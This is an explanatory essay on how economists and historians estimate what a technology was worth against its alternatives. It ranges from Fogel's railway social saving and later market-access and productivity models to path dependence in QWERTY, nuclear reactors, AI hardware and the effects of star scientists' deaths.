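Around 1960 most historians of the American economy thought it could not have grown as it did without railways. The economist Walt Rostow called the railways' influence "decisive". The evidence looked overwhelming, because boats carried six times as much freight as railways in the early 1850s, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats.

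Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that shippers' switch from boats to railways shows only that railways were cheaper, not how much cheaper. He imagined a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents on each bushel of wheat. If shipping by rail saves two cents a bushel, the merchant's profit rises by 22%, so practically everyone will abandon the boats. But the saving on all the wheat shipped would be $3.3 million a year, compared with annual output of about $12 billion for the whole economy.

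The impact of railways therefore depends on the cost difference as well as the amount of traffic. Fogel multiplied the two to get what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways.

### America in 1890 with boats and wagons

Fogel chose 1890 because he thought railways had a larger advantage over their competitors by then than in any earlier year. He began with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from Midwestern cities such as Chicago to the East and South. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile and rail less than a cent, so if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have been more than a third of national product.

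All the Midwestern market cities were on navigable water, and so were 39 of the 43 most important destinations, counting seven on waterways that had fallen out of use. Boats also charged less per ton-mile than trains. Fogel's first calculation therefore gave the absurd result that the railways had made this trade $38 million a year more expensive. He then added the costs that the boats' charges left out.

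| Cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | -38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
| Extra stocks of food | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Canals and river works paid for by taxes | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

Fogel reasoned that eastern cities could have coped with slow boats and frozen waterways by storing more food. Ice closed many routes for about five months of the year, and people had treated this and the boats' slowness as proof that water could never have replaced rail. Fogel allowed for an extra month's supply to cover slower journeys and five to cover the winter, together worth about $297 million. At 6% interest, tying up that much money costs $18 million a year, and he added $30 million for storage.

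The total is 0.6% of national product. Even if the railways had carried everything for nothing, it would have been only 1.3%.

Short journeys, from farms to the nearest market city, mattered more because the alternative was often a wagon. Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the 1964 book, reports that Fogel estimated the loss on these journeys in two ways. He first priced every shipment as if it still went, by wagon and boat, which gave 2.8% of national product. He then assumed that farmers far from water would have stopped farming, and counted the lost value of their land, which gave 2.1%. When he also assumed that people would have built more canals and better roads, the figures fell to 1.2% and 1.0%.

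Adding the 0.6% to the 1.2% gives 1.8% for farm products. Leunig says in *Social savings* (2010) that Fogel extended his results, rather crudely, to all freight but not passengers, and put the upper limit at 4.7%.

The book became famous for its result expressed as a length of time. In Davis's version, Americans without railways would have reached their January 1, 1890 income per person by March 31 of that year. In Fogel's counterfactual the railways never arrive and the economy stays a little behind, so the three months are not an expected delay in the sense used earlier. They correspond to a loss of about 1% of national product, according to the 1962 paper. At the same rate, a loss of 1.8% corresponds to more than five months and a loss of 4.7% to about fourteen.

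Fogel also tested the argument that railways had created modern industry by buying its products. Davis reports that railways accounted for 17% of the change in iron output between the early 1840s and 1860, and less than 3% of the change in manufacturing as a whole.

### Why the social saving is usually too high

Suppose a town sends 1,000 tons of flour a year to the coast by rail at $4 a ton, and sending it by boat and wagon would cost $7 a ton. The social saving is 1,000 × $3, or $3,000 a year.

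At the higher price, however, buyers might take only 600 tons. They pay $3 more for each of those tons, or $1,800 in total. They also lose the benefit of the other 400 tons, which were worth between $0 and $3 a ton more to them than the flour cost. If demand falls in a straight line, that benefit averages $1.50 a ton, so they lose another $600. The total loss is then $2,400, and the social saving overstates it by a quarter.

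Fogel wanted an overestimate, because if even an exaggerated figure was small, railways could not have been indispensable. The method is less suitable for measuring what a technology was worth, especially if the technology caused a large fall in price. Leunig calculates the error when demand has an elasticity of -1, which means buyers spend the same total whatever the price. The true gain is 95% of the social saving if the price falls by a tenth, 69% if it halves, and only 26% if it falls to a tenth of its old level.

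Leunig estimated the social saving from Ford's production line at $453 million in 1916, or about 1% of American national product. Between 1909 and 1916 the price of a Model T fell by $786, in 1916 dollars, to $360, and Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916. But many of those buyers would not have paid the 1909 price of $1,146. If the price elasticity of demand was -1, the gain was about $240 million. The estimate also assumes that Ford would have found no other way to cut costs in seven years.

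### The early critics

Some economists objected that boat operators might have charged more if they had also needed to carry the railways' freight. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel replied that doubling the cost of building his extra canals would raise the saving on farm products only from 1.8% to 1.9%. There is also some direct evidence from 1859 to 1863, when canal traffic doubled and freight rates rose for a time but ended almost where they had started.

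J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton made the point about demand in 1972, and Fogel accepted it. According to Leunig, a demand elasticity of -1 would reduce the agricultural figure by 28%.

Paul David made the opposite objection, that the social saving leaves out some benefits of cheap transport. Cheap transport lets companies sell to a whole country, and large companies can often produce more cheaply. By 1897 the retailer Sears had a 786-page mail-order catalogue, and it could hardly have delivered those goods by canal boat. David suggested that such benefits might be ten times the social saving, but Leunig notes that he named no industries and measured nothing. His objection was right in principle, but for decades nobody knew how large these benefits were.

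Equally careful researchers can also disagree about what it would have cost to use boats and wagons instead of railways. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railways at the same time as Fogel, reached an estimate about twice Fogel's upper limit for 1890.

The next-best alternative affects the estimate even more. Estimates of what railroads saved in Mexico and Brazil in the early twentieth century run from about 20% to 40% of national product. The railroads were much like those in the United States, but both countries had few canals, so without railroads people would have used wagons and pack animals.

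### Measuring access to markets

Comparing places that had a railway with places that did not is a poor way to measure its value. A new line changes business in towns it never reaches, because their customers can now buy elsewhere and their own goods can travel further. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which depends on how many people its goods can reach and at what cost. In its simple form, the market access of county c is the sum, over every other county d, of

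L_d / τ_cd^θ

where L_d is the population of county d, τ_cd is the cost of goods delivered there relative to their cost at home, and θ measures how quickly trade falls as that cost rises. If θ is 4, a town of 10,000 people adds 6,830 to the total when transport raises the price of goods by 10% (τ = 1.1), but only 1,975 when it raises the price by 50%.

Donaldson and Hornbeck used Fogel's freight rates to find the cheapest route between every pair of counties, and estimated how much the value of farmland rose when a county's access improved. They then removed the railways from the calculation. Farmland lost 60% of its value, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2% of national product.

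Fogel's comparable figure is 2.7%, apparently the sum of his 0.6% for long journeys and 2.1% for short ones before any new canals. The two totals are close, but Fogel thought that a modest extension of the canals would bring most of the abandoned land back into use and roughly halve the loss on short journeys. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that more canals and better roads would have helped little. In their model, land that stays in use also loses value as its markets become more expensive to reach, and a few canals in the Midwest do not reverse that loss.

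### When each lost worker matters

Both estimates assume that an extra worker or ton of coal adds exactly as much to the value of output as it costs. If so, little is lost beyond the transport savings when a factory never opens, because its workers and materials would be worth just as much elsewhere. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped this assumption in *Growth Off the Rails*.

They found in the census of manufactures that a typical county's factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They interpret the difference as a sign that factories were too small. For example, a firm with few competitors may restrict output to keep its prices up, or a firm may be unable to borrow enough to expand. In either case, producing more would add more value than it costs.

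In the flour example, suppose the millers add a markup of $5 a ton. Society then also loses that markup on the 400 tons that nobody buys, which adds $2,000. The total loss is $4,400, above the "upper limit" of $3,000.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing the railways would have reduced US productivity, meaning the value of all output minus the cost of producing it, by an amount worth 27% of national product. Most of the estimate comes from multiplying three numbers. The gap between what inputs add and what they cost averaged 0.132 of revenue. The inputs used would have fallen by 1.11 on a logarithmic scale, or about two-thirds. Total revenue was 1.6 times national product, because one firm's output is often another's material. The result is 0.234 on the logarithmic scale, or a fall of about 21%. The rest of the estimate comes from differences between counties.

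Inputs fall so far because the model assumes that enough people leave, or never immigrate, to keep real wages as high as they were with railways. This makes the population 66% smaller. The result changes greatly if more people stay.

| Fall in US population without railways | Productivity loss | Fall in workers' real wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% | 14% | 22% |
| 51% | 20% | 13% |
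| 66% | 27% | None |

The 33% case removes immigrants and the white American-born children of immigrants. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true figure lies between the extremes. In the 5.5% case, workers cannot leave, and they still lose a third of their real wages. The 5.5% is also in addition to the direct transport saving, so even this case gives a total about three times Fogel's 2.7%.

The newer model's estimate is larger than earlier ones mainly because it includes a gap between what inputs add and what they cost. The population assumption alone does not explain the increase, since Donaldson and Hornbeck let the population fall by 58% and still got 3.2%, and the newer model produces a similar loss of land value, 3.5%. Without the gap, the productivity effect would vanish, and if the gap existed only in manufacturing, the loss would be 16.5%. The gap is hard to measure because some of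 the missing 20 cents may have gone on costs that the census did not record.

The 27% loss is for the United States alone. People who never crossed the Atlantic would have worked elsewhere, and if their work there also added more than it cost, the world would have lost less.

In the lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) concluded that social savings are "not a meaningful upper bound". That seems right whenever a technology leads people to do more of something that was already worth more than it cost. Fogel's narrower finding, that boats could have carried the Midwest's grain at a modest extra cost, still holds.

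### Testing the imaginary canals

Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and revolutions that never happened, and some have proposed rules for making such arguments more rigorous. The standard collection is *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996). Lebow argues in *Forbidden Fruit* (2010) that people judge counterfactuals, like factual claims, by their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. Good practice is to make a small, plausible change, keep to known facts and well-supported theory, spell out each step, and look for testable implications.

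Fogel's counterfactual does worst on what Lebow calls the "minimal rewrite", the requirement that the change to history be small. No small accident would have kept railways out of the United States until 1890. Anything big enough to do so, such as the absence of good steam engines, would probably also have removed the steamers that Fogel needed on the Great Lakes. His America without railways is best treated as a way to measure their value, not as a history that nearly happened. Hornbeck and Rotemberg consider smaller changes. They estimate that productivity in 1890 would have been 9.9% lower if the network had stopped growing in 1870, and 8.7% lower if railways had charged double.

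Fogel's case for canals is very well grounded in known facts. He proposed 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, and Leunig describes how Fogel studied the terrain like a canal engineer, checking routes and gradients. When critics replied that some rivers he relied on were too shallow, Fogel answered that 5,000 miles of parallel canals would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the loss. It is harder to know how good canals would have become if engineers had spent the whole century improving them instead of railways, which is partly a question of lock-in to one design.

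The theory behind Fogel's canals assumes that merchants would choose the cheapest route, which is reasonable, and that prices everywhere matched costs, which is a much weaker assumption. Hornbeck and Rotemberg replaced the latter and estimated that the canals would have made up only 12% of the productivity loss.

Fogel made his steps unusually explicit, so anyone who thinks $6 million is too little for lost cargo can change the figure and recalculate the total. But Davis points out that Fogel never ran the mathematical method he proposed for finding the cheapest set of routes, and instead used the routes he assumed it would produce.

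The canal argument has several testable implications. If water was a good substitute, railways should have helped places on navigable water less than others, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that they did. The main lines, which mostly ran alongside good water routes, should also have saved little relative to their traffic, and Fishlow attributed only 8% of the total saving to them. Countries with few canals should have gained more, as Mexico and Brazil apparently did, but the estimates for Russia (4.6%), Colombia (4.8%) and China (0.5%) are low. Leunig suggests reasons such as good rivers or too few lines, but without separate evidence, these explanations could reconcile the argument with almost any result.

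### Ten years without the new crops

A technology's late arrival is often a more believable counterfactual than its permanent absence. In the Green Revolution, which began in the 1960s, farmers in developing countries adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and other crops. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the losses a ten-year delay would have caused.

One study compared countries using differences in when breeders released improved varieties of each crop. When better wheat appears, a country with a good climate for wheat should pull ahead of one better suited to cassava. Comparing such countries before and after each release helps to separate the effect of the seeds from everything else that was changing, though it cannot capture effects that all the countries shared, such as cheaper food on world markets. The study found that the new varieties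 raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" estimates that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010 and its population 223 million larger. The accumulated loss would have been $83 trillion, about one year of world output. The estimate accounts for the gradual spread of high-yielding crop varieties, which is necessary for valuing a delay.

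Blattman, in *The most important economic event of the past century*, quotes researchers' estimate that without the Green Revolution, incomes in the developing world might be half what they are. The researchers call this a "somewhat implausible counterfactual". Somebody would presumably have bred better crops eventually.

The $83 trillion is the cost of delaying ten crops by ten years, not an estimate of the impact of Norman Borlaug, the American wheat breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his work and is often credited with the Green Revolution. The varieties came mainly from public-sector institutions, according to tutor2u's *the green revolution and long term economic growth*. Suppose that without Borlaug the new wheats would have arrived two years later and the other crops on time, and that wheat provided a quarter of the benefit. Scaling the $83 trillion in proportion puts the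 cost of his absence at about $4 trillion. If another breeder was a month behind him, the cost would have been less than $200 billion. If his success with wheat persuaded governments to pay for research on rice, it could have been far more than $4 trillion. Data on yields and incomes cannot show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

The same limit applies to every estimate of a technology's value over its next-best alternative. Leunig reports that the historian Nick von Tunzelmann put the social saving from James Watt's improvements to the steam engine at about 0.1% of British national product in 1800. If Watt had never lived, Britain would have lost that amount in 1800 only if nobody else had made similar improvements by then.

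## Cases where early choices fixed a technology's path

When a technology improves with use, rivals such as the canals in Fogel's study may look worse partly because engineers neglected them. Economists call a process path-dependent if early, perhaps accidental, events determine which of several possible outcomes lasts, so a choice that looked minor at the time can have a trajectory effect.

### Arthur's model

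The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses and keeps whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

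Suppose each buyer values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7.5, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. A buyer who prefers B will then take A anyway once A is three adopters ahead. This is what happens if the first three buyers all prefer A and the next three all prefer B:

| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A |
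| 2 | A | 11 | 7.5 | A |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7.5 | A |
| 4 | B | 10.5 | 10 | A |
| 5 | B | 11.5 | 10 | A |
| 6 | B | 12.5 | 10 | A |

From the fourth buyer on, everyone chooses A regardless of taste, so the market is locked in to A. If the same six people had arrived in the opposite order, all six would have bought B. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would have kept the fourth buyer with B, but after a hundred people have adopted A, the subsidy would have to exceed 97.5.

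With these numbers, A and B are equally likely to win, and one of them takes a decisive lead after nine buyers on average. Until then, each extra adopter of A adds 1/6 to A's chance of winning, and after that an extra adopter has no effect on the outcome. If the decisive lead were 300 buyers instead of three, each adopter would add only 1/600, so in a large market an accident usually has to involve many people or one very big customer to change the outcome.

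The better technology can lose. Suppose the people who prefer A value it at 12 instead of 10, so they switch only when B is five ahead. The average buyer would then be better off by 1 if everyone used A rather than B, but B still wins with probability 3/(3 + 5), or three times in eight.

An inferior technology can win without an accident, however. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A and so does everyone after, every time, although B would have been better from the fourth buyer on if the earlier buyers had chosen it. An accident can also pick a winner that is no worse than the alternative. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise. Clocks could all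 have ended up turning that way, and nobody would be worse off. The only question that matters for trajectory effects is whether another outcome was possible, but debates about lock-in have mostly been about whether the winner was inferior.

The model assumes that buyers never look ahead and that nobody owns a technology and can cut its price to win customers, so it leaves out some ways of escaping lock-in. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) describes a laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had volunteers choose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, the volunteers never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a large head start. Hossain and Morgan concluded that this kind of lock-in is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets, according to *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021). But volunteers in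 a laboratory can switch more easily than millions of people who have each spent months learning a skill.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known case involves the skill of typing. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. The letter bars in his machine tended to jam, so he moved the keys out of alphabetical order. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and settled the layout now known as QWERTY. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold machines that did not jam in this way, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY.

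David's explanation is touch typing, which began on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists knew. As evidence that the industry had chosen "the wrong system", David cited US Navy experiments with a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in the 1930s. The navy had reported that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

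*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis made the case again in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In a navy study of the two keyboards, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

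A government trial in the mid-1950s had better controls. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly. In two trials in the 1970s, typists had also only roughly regained their old speed after 100 hours.

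These trials are good evidence against retraining people who already type. They are much weaker evidence about which layout would have been better for people who had never learned either, which is the comparison that matters for the 1890s. Dvorak's own studies used beginners, but the groups differed in age, ability and hours of teaching. The best evidence on the layouts themselves comes from ergonomics. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) reports three studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and a computer simulation of expert typing in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981) also gave about 5%. At 5%, somebody who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,000 hours of typing, or a year of full-time work, to make up the time.

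Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular story that QWERTY won because the only touch typist in America, Frank McGurrin, happened to use it in an 1888 contest. Newspapers of the time reported many contests. Thomas Osborne had typed 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and at a contest in New York McGurrin beat the runner-up by 95.8 to 95.2. They conclude that other keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. That rules out a victory by default, but if the rivals were about equally good, something other than the layout could more easily have decided between them.

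*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) presents a newer challenge, arguing that QWERTY was a clever design rather than an accident. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam, and QWERTY gave them letters that rarely appear next to each other in English. A 145,000-word book by Mark Twain contains only 146 such pairs, compared with 2,358 if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout. But this does not rule out path dependence. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) allows a "historical accident" to be a rational choice, provided that the reasons for it had nothing to do with the consequences that interest us now. Sholes was trying to prevent jams, which are no longer a problem.

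Without Sholes, typewriters would probably still have appeared at about the same time, though the keyboard in use today might be different. This is a plausible trajectory effect, but the ergonomic evidence suggests that his layout has slowed typists by a few per cent at most.

### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

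Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early for submarines, even though they were widely considered inferior. Light water suited submarines because it allows a compact reactor. The same naval programme then built the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. When electricity companies began ordering reactors in quantity, American manufacturers already had years of experience with this type. In Arthur's model, the navy would be a very large early buyer with unusual preferences.

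Rival reactor designs also had powerful backers, which is the main evidence against lock-in. Britain opened its first gas-cooled station in 1956, and Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make such reactors the world's standard. France sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them, according to an earlier history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Light-water reactors may simply have been cheaper, since a compact reactor takes less material to build. Britain continued with an improved gas-cooled design, suffered long delays, and eventually ordered a light-water station. By then, however, light-water reactors had far more operating experience behind them. American firms had also sold some early stations at fixed prices below cost to win the market, so the outcome is consistent with both merit and lock-in.

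The navy had reasons to prefer light water. It tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine but replaced it after trouble with leaks. A smaller or later submarine programme is therefore a more plausible counterfactual than one in which the navy chose another reactor type. Such a programme would have removed much of light water's head start, but whether another type would have become dominant depends on how good the alternatives would have become. The belief that light water is inferior rests largely on engineers' estimates for reactors that nobody built in comparable numbers. Canada's heavy-water design survived, so the lock-in was never complete.

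### Watt's patent

A patent can also push a technology onto another path by making rivals look for a way around it. James Watt's 1769 patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered an engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and got much of their power from the vacuum that condensing created. High-pressure steam can drive the piston directly and then be released into the air, so a high-pressure engine needs no condenser. It can also be small enough to move itself. The Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick was building such engines by about 1800 and ran one on rails in 1804.

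In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), George Selgin and John Turner argued that Watt's patent encouraged the development of high-pressure steam engines, contrary to the traditional view that the patent and Watt's hostility to high pressure held them back until 1800. Cornish mine owners resented paying Watt, and on their account Trevithick revived the neglected idea of a high-pressure engine to avoid the patent. Watt's specification had mentioned engines that released their steam into the air, so this way around the patent was legally doubtful, but it still attracted people willing to take the risk.

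The dates are consistent with Watt's patent having either delayed or hastened high-pressure steam engines in Britain. Development in a place where the patent did not apply is a better test. Oliver Evans, in Philadelphia, had no need to avoid a British patent, and he developed high-pressure engines at about the same time as Trevithick. High-pressure engines therefore probably did not depend on Watt's patent, though it may have shifted the timing of their arrival in Britain by some years in either direction.

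### Conditions for a trajectory effect

One person's choice can have a trajectory effect only if other workable technologies of similar merit existed, increasing returns or high switching costs were strong enough to keep the winner in place, and the choice came before the market locked in. David called for much the same evidence in a 1999 paper. A historian should identify a moment with several feasible paths, each stable enough that they would not soon have converged, and show that nobody chose the actual path because of the consequences now in question.

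Most inventions fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Often there is no good alternative. For example, the seven men who separately discovered stainless steel all used chromium, because chromium keeps the steel from rusting. Switching is also often easy, as when a doctor starts prescribing a better drug.

Returns can also fall with use, and an early lead then gradually stops mattering. Dam builders use the best sites first, so hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, and other sources of electricity keep a share of the market. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton.

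The third condition excludes most individuals, who arrive after others have settled the main choices. Even a real lock-in may not last. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that computers replaced typewriters and Windows replaced DOS, and David accepts that keyboards and railway gauges are unusual in staying fixed for so long. If people switch to the better technology after ten years, the loss is much like that from a ten-year delay.

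Petrol cars may meet all three conditions. Arthur suggests that they gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. But this was a calculation for a possible design, while petrol engines had already had seventy years of improvement on real roads. Nobody can say what problems steam cars would have met on the road, or how engineers would have solved them.

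### Could science have gone differently?

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a successful science could have reached different results, a question Ian Hacking posed in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). Inevitabilists think any physics as successful as ours would have had to contain roughly the same findings, while contingentists think an equally successful physics could have differed in substance, not just in wording. Both accept that physics might have developed later or not at all. Hacking's main example was Andrew Pickering's claim, in *Constructing Quarks* (1984), that particle physics could have flourished without quarks.

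Inevitabilists can point to cases where people made the same discovery independently. Adams and Leverrier both predicted Neptune because there was a planet to find. Successful theories also predict things that nobody was looking for, which would be a strange coincidence if each theory were only one option among many. Any rival theory would have to explain the same experiments, so one that had succeeded for a century might turn out to be our own theory in unfamiliar notation.

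The contingentists' best argument is that physicists adjust their instruments, their reading of the data and their theories until they all fit together. A good fit shows that this combination works, but another might have worked as well. Independent discoverers usually share textbooks and apparatus, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Once a research programme leads, it also attracts the students and the money, which gives it increasing returns of its own.

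Inevitabilists often reply that contingentists should produce the rival science or drop the claim. The philosopher Léna Soler calls this demand unreasonable. Thousands of people took generations to build modern physics, and no philosopher can assemble a second one for comparison. Both sides would therefore expect no rival to exist. Her objection protects contingentism from an easy refutation, but it isn't evidence that an unbuilt science would have succeeded.

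After 1900, the biologist William Bateson promoted Mendel's work on peas as the basis of a new science of heredity. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas come in many shades, not simply yellow or green, and that an inherited factor's effect depends on the rest of the organism and its surroundings. Weldon died suddenly in 1906, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished. In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), Gregory Radick argues that if Weldon had lived, genetics might have put this variability at its centre, and people would now be less inclined to believe that genes fix their fate. Radick's scenario requires only that one man survive an illness, which is the kind of small change that Lebow's rules favour.

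Radick and his colleagues also created a university genetics course organised around Weldon's ideas. Their students finished with less deterministic views of genes than they had started with, while the views of students on a conventional course did not change. The study was small and exploratory, but it is some evidence that genetics could have had a different emphasis, and that this would have affected what people believe. The course drew on a century of results from geneticists in Mendel's tradition, so it cannot show whether Weldon's followers would have made the same findings, or how soon.

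### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that artificial intelligence research is path dependent, because an idea can succeed by suiting the available hardware and software rather than by being better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Researchers had worked out the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran the networks slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic involved, and neural networks took over the field after AlexNet's success in 2012.

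Returns to adoption are clearly increasing for AI models and chips. Chip designers cater to the most popular kinds of model, and researchers prefer models that run quickly on the chips they have. Hooker worries that this leaves promising ideas behind because existing hardware makes them look worse than they are.

Neural networks lost out to other approaches for a couple of decades and then won, so they are an example of a delay, not a trajectory effect. A trajectory effect would require ideas that never recovered, even though they would have been as good as the ones that won. Such ideas are hard to identify because they were never fully developed.

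Mince and colleagues, including Hooker, later tested parts of the argument in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) by trying to move functions from widely used machine-learning software to other types of chip. Some of the software lost more than 40% of its key functions, and some of what still worked became far slower. This supports the claim that switching is difficult, but it doesn't show whether switching would have led to anything better.

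Albert Gu and Tri Dao's *Mamba* (2023) provides more direct evidence about the designs that lost out. Transformers, the dominant design for language models since soon after 2017, process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Older recurrent networks processed words one at a time and used the same chips inefficiently. Gu and Dao redesigned a relative of the recurrent network to suit the chips' memory, and their model matched transformers twice its size at predicting text. Hardware had apparently helped hold this family of models back. But researchers found a way around the obstacle in about six years without a new kind of chip, so in this case too, hardware seems to have delayed an idea more than it excluded one.

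## Natural experiments that remove people, knowledge or barriers

Nobody can compare the genetics that developed after Weldon's death with the genetics he might have shaped. But hundreds of other eminent scientists have died in mid-career, and economists can compare their fields with those of similar scientists who lived. These deaths serve as natural experiments, in which an outside event removes a person, a source of knowledge or a legal barrier for reasons unrelated to how the work was going.

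It matters why someone left a field, because people usually leave for reasons connected with its prospects. If a chemist abandons a subject and it then stagnates, the chemist may have seen that the good problems were running out. A fatal heart attack avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the state of the field.

When a scientist dies, economists can observe what rivals did next, whereas a historian who imagines Bell dying in February 1876 has to guess what Gray would have done. The economists then use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened had the scientist lived.

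### What the comparison group does

Economists often estimate the effect of a scientist's death on collaborators with a difference in differences, which compares the change in their output with the change among collaborators of similar scientists who lived. Suppose the first group published ten papers a year before the death and nine a year afterwards, while the second group went from ten to eleven over the same period. The estimated loss is two papers a year, whereas looking at the first group alone would give one. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the death, which is easier to believe if their output had moved together for years beforehand.

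Leaving out the comparison can even give an estimate the wrong sign. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The number of papers in these fields rose until about two years before the death and then fell, but it fell more steeply in the fields of similar scientists who lived. Without that comparison, the deaths might appear to have caused the decline.

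A "field" here is a very small area. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003, published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores. A search program found 72 papers on closely related subjects, and these made up one field. Azoulay and colleagues compared it with ten other fields, built the same way from papers that *Science* published that year. Each of those papers was by a living star of similar age and had a similar number of authors and citations. In total, they compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

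### When a star scientist dies

The earlier paper *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured how a star scientist's death affected the star's coauthors. It included only stars who died suddenly at 67 or younger, because their colleagues had no time to prepare. The 112 stars had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. After the death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% relative to that of similar scientists, and it did not recover.

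The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on subjects close to the star's, but not for coauthors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than access to money.

This seems to show that stars are hard to replace, but it leaves out everyone who had never worked with them. In the study of 452 deaths, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's field than the comparison group would predict, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the smaller percentage mattered more. The net change is roughly 0.89 × 8.6 - 0.11 × 20.7, or a rise of 5.4%. The direct estimate was 5.2%, with enough uncertainty that the true change could have been zero. (Both figures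 exclude the star's own papers.)

The newcomers also changed what the field was about. Most had published little or nothing in it before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas and on literature from outside the field. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

It is less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Few of the stars had formal power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. The increase was about 13% in the fields of the more heavily cited stars and 4% in the others, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders also entered less where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over grants and journals. But these comparisons are between different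 kinds of field, and something else about those fields could explain the differences.

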